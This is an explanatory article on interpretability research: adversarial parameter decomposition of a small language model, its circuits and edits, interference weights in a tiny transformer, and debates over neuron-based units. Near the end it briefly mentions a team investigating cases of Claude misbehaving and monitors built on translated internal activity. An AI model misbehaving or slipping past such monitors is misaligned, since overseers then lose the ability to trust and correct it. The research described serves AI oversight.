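Take a layer with two inputs and two outputs. The first output is twice the first input plus the second, and the second output is the first input plus twice the second. Suppose the layer only ever receives (1, 1), which it turns into (3, 3), or (1, −1), which it leaves unchanged. Here are two ways to split its four weights:

| Piece | Weights (top row; bottom row) | Output for (1, 1) | Output for (1, −1) |
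|---|---|---|---|
| Column 1 | 2, 0; 1, 0 | (2, 1) | (2, 1) |
| Column 2 | 0, 1; 0, 2 | (1, 2) | (−1, −2) |
| Sum | 1.5, 1.5; 1.5, 1.5 | (3, 3) | (0, 0) |
| Difference | 0.5, −0.5; −0.5, 0.5 | (0, 0) | (1, −1) |

The two column pieces add up to the original table, and so do the sum and difference pieces. Every input needs both column pieces but only one of the sum and difference pieces, so we can remove the other for that input without any effect. We could not have found the sum and difference split by sorting the weights into groups, because each of the four weights belongs partly to both pieces.

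The better split depends on the inputs. If the layer received only (1, 0) and (0, 1), the column split would be better, because each input would need only one column, whereas the other split would need both the sum and the difference.

### What makes a split a good one

The earliest version of the method, attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), and its successor, stochastic parameter decomposition (SPD), dealt mainly with toy models. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, applied the idea to a complete, though small, language model. They call their version adversarial parameter decomposition, or VPD. It trains the pieces to meet four conditions:

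1. The pieces add up to the original weights. (An extra piece holds any remaining difference, and training keeps it small.)
2. As few pieces as possible matter for any one input.
3. The other pieces can be removed in any combination, completely or partly, without changing the model's predictions.
4. Each piece is simple. Otherwise the whole model could count as a single piece.

Rank-one pieces are already fairly simple, and VPD adds a penalty for pieces that matter on many inputs. It also allows more pieces than a table has rows or columns, since a model in superposition can have more features than neurons.

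A second network, trained alongside the pieces, estimates how important each piece is for each token on a scale from 0 to 1. A piece with importance 1 must stay at full strength, while one with importance 0 may run at any strength from 0 to 1, and the model's predictions should stay the same. Training lowers the importance of as many pieces as it can while keeping the predictions close to the original model's.

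### Why the method needs an adversary

The third condition is much stricter than a test that removes all the unimportant pieces at once. Suppose we add two more pieces alongside the sum and the difference, one with all four weights at 1 and the other with all four at −1. They cancel, so the pieces still add up to the original weights. For the input (1, 1), the new pieces output (2, 2) and (−2, −2). Removing both changes nothing, but removing only the second changes the layer's output from (3, 3) to (5, 5), so both count as important under the third condition. Training also penalizes having many important pieces, which favors removing the useless pair.

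Nobody can test every combination of thousands of pieces. SPD tested random combinations, but these can miss a problem when many small effects cancel. For example, 100 supposedly unimportant pieces might each change a token's score by 0.1, with half raising it and half lowering it. If each piece runs at a random strength, the score typically changes by about 0.3. Removing only the pieces that lower the score changes it by 5.

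VPD searches for such harmful combinations by using gradient ascent to adjust the strengths of the unimportant pieces so that the model's predictions change as much as possible. It then trains the pieces so that even these adjustments have little effect on the predictions.

Bushnaq and colleagues justify this strictness with an extreme example. For each training text, we could invent a piece that reproduces the model's output on that text, and call all the other pieces unimportant. With only the right piece switched on, the predictions would be perfect, but the pieces would form a lookup table unrelated to how the model works. The table fails once other pieces can be on at the same time, because they interfere. If the unimportant pieces really are harmless, we can combine the set of pieces that explains one text with the set that explains another, and the combined set will still explain both.

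### How many pieces each token needs

The model has four layers and 67 million parameters, and was trained on general text. Bushnaq and colleagues split the 24 tables of weights in its attention and feed-forward layers into pieces. They allowed up to 38,912 pieces, but only 9,972 were in use after training. On average, 205 pieces mattered for each token, about 2% of those in use.

The description is short for one token but not for the whole model. Each piece of an attention table takes 1,536 numbers, and each piece of a feed-forward table takes 3,840. All the pieces together therefore take between 15 and 38 million numbers, compared with about 28 million in the original 24 tables. The pieces for a single token take less than a million.

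Using only the important pieces also has a cost:

| Pieces in use | Loss on new text |
|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 |
| All pieces | 2.72 |
| Important pieces, with the rest at random strengths | 2.84 |
| Important pieces only | 2.94–3.02 |

The last row gives a range because the loss depends on how important a piece must be to be kept. At these losses, the model predicts about as well as the original did after 8% to 12% of its training. The loss is lower when the supposedly unimportant pieces run at random strengths than when they are removed, so some of them must help the model predict.

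The adversary did much more damage. The researchers measured the damage with the KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of predictions are identical and grows as they move apart. The divergence from the original model was 0.83 after the adversary had searched for harmful strengths for 20 steps, 3.84 after 80 steps, and 40.2 after 320. The third condition therefore holds only against a weak adversary.

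Complete resistance to adversarial removals may be the wrong goal, because a thorough adversary can exploit random interference in parts of the model that have no role in the task. Bushnaq and colleagues do not know how much resistance is enough, but they suggest asking which removals someone would realistically make when studying or editing a model.

### Comparison with transcoders

The usual way to get readable units from a dense model is to train a *transcoder*, a substitute for feed-forward layers in which only a few units are active at a time. Lindsey and colleagues used this kind of substitute to trace how Claude adds 36 and 59. But the units belong to a different network, so we cannot tell directly from an explanation based on them which of the original weights to change.

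Bushnaq and colleagues replaced all four feed-forward layers with either VPD's pieces or transcoders, and compared how much the loss rose for a given number of active parts. The loss rose less with VPD under all three ways of counting the parts. However, they had trained VPD to reproduce the model's final predictions, which is close to what the test measures, and the transcoders to reproduce each layer's activity. When they trained both on the same goals, VPD no longer had a clear advantage, although it held up better when tested on a goal it had not been trained for.

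To test how readable the pieces were, the researchers gave an AI model several passages in which a piece mattered and one in which it did not, and asked it to find the odd one out. The model did about as well with VPD's pieces as with ordinary transcoder units, provided the researchers ignored importances below 0.1.

### Attention rules that span several heads

VPD also works on attention layers, which transcoders do not cover. Researchers usually study attention one head at a time, but a single computation can span several heads.

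A head uses one table of weights to compute *queries*, which describe the information to look for from the current position, and another to compute *keys*, which describe the information available at each earlier position. The better a query matches an earlier position's key, the more attention that position gets. If both tables are sums of pieces, each attention score, which measures this match, is a sum with one term for each pair of a query piece and a key piece. In the second layer of this model, 15 query pieces and 48 key pieces give 720 pairs.

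One pair of pieces makes the model attend to the tokens it has just read. Its query piece matters on 96.7% of tokens and its key piece on 99.8%. Both pieces have substantial weights in several heads, so the rule is not located only in the second-layer head that puts about 60% of its attention on the previous token. Subtracting the pair's contribution removed attention to recent tokens in every head that had attended to them strongly. Removing other query pieces had little effect.

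Judging by their weights, the heads mostly read different information from the recent tokens. The model may therefore use several heads because each can carry only a limited amount of information. Bushnaq and colleagues consider this evidence weak.

The same query piece also pairs with a key piece that responds to punctuation, brackets and line breaks, directing attention back to the last boundary in the text. Different heads cover different distances. A third behaviour is more concentrated, relying mostly on two of the layer's six heads. When the model processes a verb such as "is" or "seems", a query piece directs attention to an earlier "it" or "there". This mechanism is crude and sometimes links a verb to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence.

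So the first two rules look distributed when we list the heads involved, but much more compact when we list the pieces. The third is fairly local in both lists.

### The princess and her crown

Bushnaq and colleagues then traced a few predictions through the whole model. In "The princess lost her crown", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586 after "lost". They looked for the smallest set of pieces that would preserve this prediction, once with an adversary attacking the remaining pieces and once without. The probability of "her" in each case was:

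| Strength of the other pieces | 6 pieces (found without an adversary) | 150 pieces (found with one) |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.895 | 1.000 |
| Random | 0.969 | 0.999 |
| Chosen by an adversary | below 0.0005 | 0.443 |

An appealing interpretation is that four of the six pieces form a path that detects that "princess" is female and carries this to the position of "lost" through attention in the last layer, while the other two respond to the verb "lost" and make a pronoun more likely. The six pieces also produce "her" after "The lady lost". In the full model, removing the last piece on the four-piece path changes the top prediction to "his".

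But the six pieces give their prediction a higher probability than the full model does, which is a warning sign. They leave out the pieces that make other continuations more likely and the pieces that make them less likely. Drori's pruned circuits could mislead for a similar reason.

The set of 150 is more faithful but hard to read, and the researchers did not try to explain all of it. For "The prince lost his crown", they found a set of 160 pieces, 95 of which are also in the first set. The small set for "his" seems less specific to gender. When they used it on the sentence about the princess, the model predicted "his", which suggests that the model defaults to "his" unless something signals a woman.

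### Closing an angle bracket

After "< u , v", the model gives ">" a probability of 0.547. The set that withstands an adversary contains 158 pieces, most of them specialised for closing brackets and similar marks.

Attention in the second layer brings information about the opening bracket to the current position. This helps trigger a more specific search in the third layer, which looks for an opening mark and copies its type. Two feed-forward pieces then raise the probability of ">" in particular. Removing one lowers that probability to 0.158, removing the other to 0.243, and removing both to 0.046. The model then gives more probability to other marks, such as ")", so it still predicts a closing mark.

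Without an adversary, 14 pieces were enough. Gao and colleagues also pruned without an adversary, so their 12-node circuit for quotation marks should be compared with the 14 pieces, not the 158, although nodes and pieces are different units.

These diagrams show how strongly one piece influenced another in a particular sentence. They are incomplete as readable rules because they do not give the formula for how the second piece responds to the first, and without it we cannot run the diagram in place of the model.

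### Turning every emoticon into a surprised face

Because the pieces are made of the model's own weights, changing one edits the model directly. Bushnaq and colleagues tried to make the model complete every emoticon as a surprised face by predicting "o" after the eyes. They could not just link the colon to "o", because colons also appear in ordinary text.

They found six pieces in the third layer that respond to a colon or similar mark only when it begins an emoticon. They changed one piece's output list so that it strongly raised the score of "o". They left its input list unchanged, so the piece still responded to the same texts.

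The hand edit worked, and the researchers compared its side effects with those of ordinary fine-tuning of the same table. Fine-tuning on 10 examples disturbed nearby text less than the hand edit did, but disturbed distant text more. Fine-tuning on 947 examples disturbed both less than the hand edit did.

The hand edit needed no training examples once the decomposition existed. The fine-tuning also depended on the decomposition, because the researchers used the chosen piece to find the emoticons to train on. They say they picked this task because the model seemed to have a few pieces used only for emoticons. A rule that shares its pieces with other rules would be a much harder test.

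### From 2.9 million weights to 331 million

Finding readable units is only half the work, since we also have to describe how they connect. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, counted those connections in a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters. They used units that are mostly easy to name: 4,096 tokens, 1,024 positions in the text and 4,096 transcoder features. They then multiplied the model's tables together to calculate how strongly each unit affects every other:

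| Connection | Calculation | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Input to output token | 5,120 × 4,096 | 21.0 million |
| Input to feature | 5,120 × 4,096 | 21.0 million |
| Feature to output token | 4,096 × 4,096 | 16.8 million |
| Input to output token, through four attention heads | 4 × 5,120 × 4,096 | 83.9 million |
| Input to feature, through four attention heads | 4 × 5,120 × 4,096 | 83.9 million |
| Pairs of inputs that determine attention | 4 × 5,120 × 5,120 | 104.9 million |

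The 5,120 inputs are the tokens and positions. The total is about 331 million. The original model needs far fewer numbers because everything passes through a residual stream only 256 numbers wide. Thousands of tokens and features share those 256 dimensions, so their directions overlap, and making a connection the model needs also creates others.

Turner, Wu and Batson call the connections that do nothing useful *interference weights*. Their main example is the word ACETYLCHOLINE, in which the model has to predict "E" after the token "IN". The strongest direct connection from "IN" leads to "utions", although "utions" never follows "IN" in the training text. The model still does well because it combines three paths. The direct path gives its highest score to " Mrs", attention to "ely", and the feed-forward layer to "ATION", but only "E" scores fairly highly on all three.

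The size of a connection can therefore be misleading. The researchers measured two other things. A connection's *helpfulness* is the average rise in loss when they remove it, and its *effectiveness* is an estimate of how much it changes the predictions, for better or worse. For a connection that leads straight to an output token, the formula is

effectiveness = ½ × w² × average of s²p(1 − p)

where w is the size of the connection, s is how active its source is, and p is the probability the model gives the token. Suppose s is 1. A connection of size 2 to a token with a probability of 0.0001 has an effectiveness of about 0.0002. A connection of size 0.5 to a token with a probability of 0.4 has 0.03, which is 150 times as much. This is why the connection to "utions" hardly affects the predictions, although it is large.

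### Removing the interference

The researchers then removed connections, starting with the least effective. They report the loss in nats, the unit used with natural logarithms. A rise of 0.01 nats means the probability the model gives the right token falls by about 1% on average.

| Connections kept | Number | Rise in loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 182 million | 0.0001 |
| 30% | 99 million | 0.01 |
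| 15% | 50 million | 0.07 |

So most connections barely matter, but the remaining 30% are still 34 times as many as the model's parameters. Keeping only 1%, which is about as many connections as the model has parameters, made the predictions much worse.

A better way of choosing which connections to remove would probably not help much. In a random sample of 7,765 connections, 47.6% lowered the loss on average. Even counting only the clear cases, the full set must contain tens of millions of helpful connections.

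However, Turner, Wu and Batson estimate that 2.43% of the connections, about 8 million, provide 90% of the total benefit. That is less than three times the number of parameters, and 8 million readable connections might be better than 2.9 million unreadable weights. But they measured the benefit of each connection separately, and removing many at once could have a different effect.

### Why readable units can still need a long account

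Suppose a model follows the rule that tokens that begin a word are more likely after a token that ends one. If 1,000 tokens end words and 2,000 begin them, describing the rule token by token takes 2 million connections, one for each pair. The tokens are all readable and each connection is helpful, but the rule, which fits in one sentence, is hard to see in the list. Adding a unit for "a word has just ended" reduces the description to 1,000 connections into the unit and 2,000 out of it. In parameter decomposition, the rule is a single rank-one piece that reads from the word-ending tokens and writes to the word-beginning ones.

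Turner, Wu and Batson similarly suggest that the same model might be sparse in other units, such as languages or parts of speech. Parameter decomposition could help find these units, but it would not remove interference. Turner, Wu and Batson expect similar interference between VPD's pieces, which also communicate through the residual stream. About 10,000 of these pieces form nearly 50 million pairs.

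Even a short list of connections can mislead when several paths combine. One feature in the tiny model is active mainly at line breaks in computer code. Its largest positive inputs on the direct path come from positions in the text, which suggests that it tracks position. But a second path, through attention, almost exactly cancels these inputs. Attention gives the feature similar input at line breaks and other blank spaces, and the connections that matter are the negative ones from the other spaces, which stop it from becoming active there.

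### Do the parts belong to the model or to the method?

When Bushnaq and colleagues repeated the decomposition with half, twice and four times as many pieces available, the number in use and the quality of the predictions stayed about the same. This is the best evidence that VPD finds structure in the model. By contrast, transcoders with more features available split broad features into narrower ones, so the number they find depends partly on how many the researcher allows. VPD also recovers the known mechanisms of toy models, and any combination of its pieces is a possible set of weights for the original network.

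But a stable number of pieces does not show that they are the right ones. The training balances five terms, and Bushnaq and colleagues have no reason to think that their measures of simplicity are the best. The two-by-two table shows that the best split depends on the inputs as well as the weights, so pieces found with general text could be the wrong ones for a model that mostly writes code. The damage done by a longer adversarial search is another reason for doubt. Bushnaq and colleagues also note that, to call any pieces right, one first has to accept that a real network has "ground truth" mechanisms.

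Other recent work argues instead that the model's own neurons are good enough. Neurons also split the weights into rank-one pieces, each a table containing only one neuron's input weights. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata counts each neuron's positive and negative activity separately and estimates that, in the language model Qwen3-32B, about 90% of neurons have one main job and another 7% or so have two related jobs. He says the figures depend on how much weak activity one counts and what one regards as a single job.

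Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, tested this in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations for each input raised the loss by only 2.9%. Given a neuron's description, an AI model could distinguish passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy, though this is a fairly easy test. In a harder test, simulating a neuron's strong activity from its description repaired 73% of the repairable damage caused by switching the neuron off.

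These results conflict with the view that most neurons in large models combine unrelated functions. Part of the disagreement is about what to measure. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at both what activates a neuron and what the neuron adds to the output. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active for two seemingly unrelated things, a password-cracking program and the author of a Gospel, but it adds the name "John" in both cases. In their sample, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of cases.

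Shone and Dunlap also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, but that most of these neurons represent something related to the fact. The fact is therefore still readable even though it is spread across many neurons.

These results do not show that VPD's pieces are wrong. Neurons exist only in the feed-forward layers, so we cannot use them to describe an attention rule that spans several heads. The studies also used models of very different sizes, and Tigges and colleagues did not use an adversary in their removals. But if several splits of the same weights are readable, we cannot tell from readability alone which one the model uses. We would have to compare how well each split predicts the effect of new changes to the weights.

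### The prospects of a complete account

Two of the largest interpretability teams have moved away from trying to explain a whole model. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) announced that Google DeepMind's team had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems whose solutions would directly help make AI safe. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) described a similar change at Anthropic. The team's long-term aim had been to break models down into readable components and describe how these produce behaviour. Lindsey reports that a complete account has proven difficult, and the team now favours work likely to improve safety within 18 months.

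Besides the difficulty, Lindsey also writes that newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down, and that the team increasingly has to investigate cases in which Claude misbehaved. The team needs answers on both sooner than a full decomposition could provide them. Translating a model's internal activity into text has been easier, and Anthropic already bases some of its monitors on it, though the team does not consider these tools reliable enough to be the main defence.

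A complete account may still be possible despite the change of priorities. Cammarata, who works at Goodfire, the company behind VPD, thinks the outlook may be far better than researchers had feared, because nobody has to untangle a network before studying it. If neurons are readable, researchers could use them as the units. But a model with a million neurons has about half a trillion pairs of neurons, and researchers would still have to find out which connections matter and which of those express the same rule.
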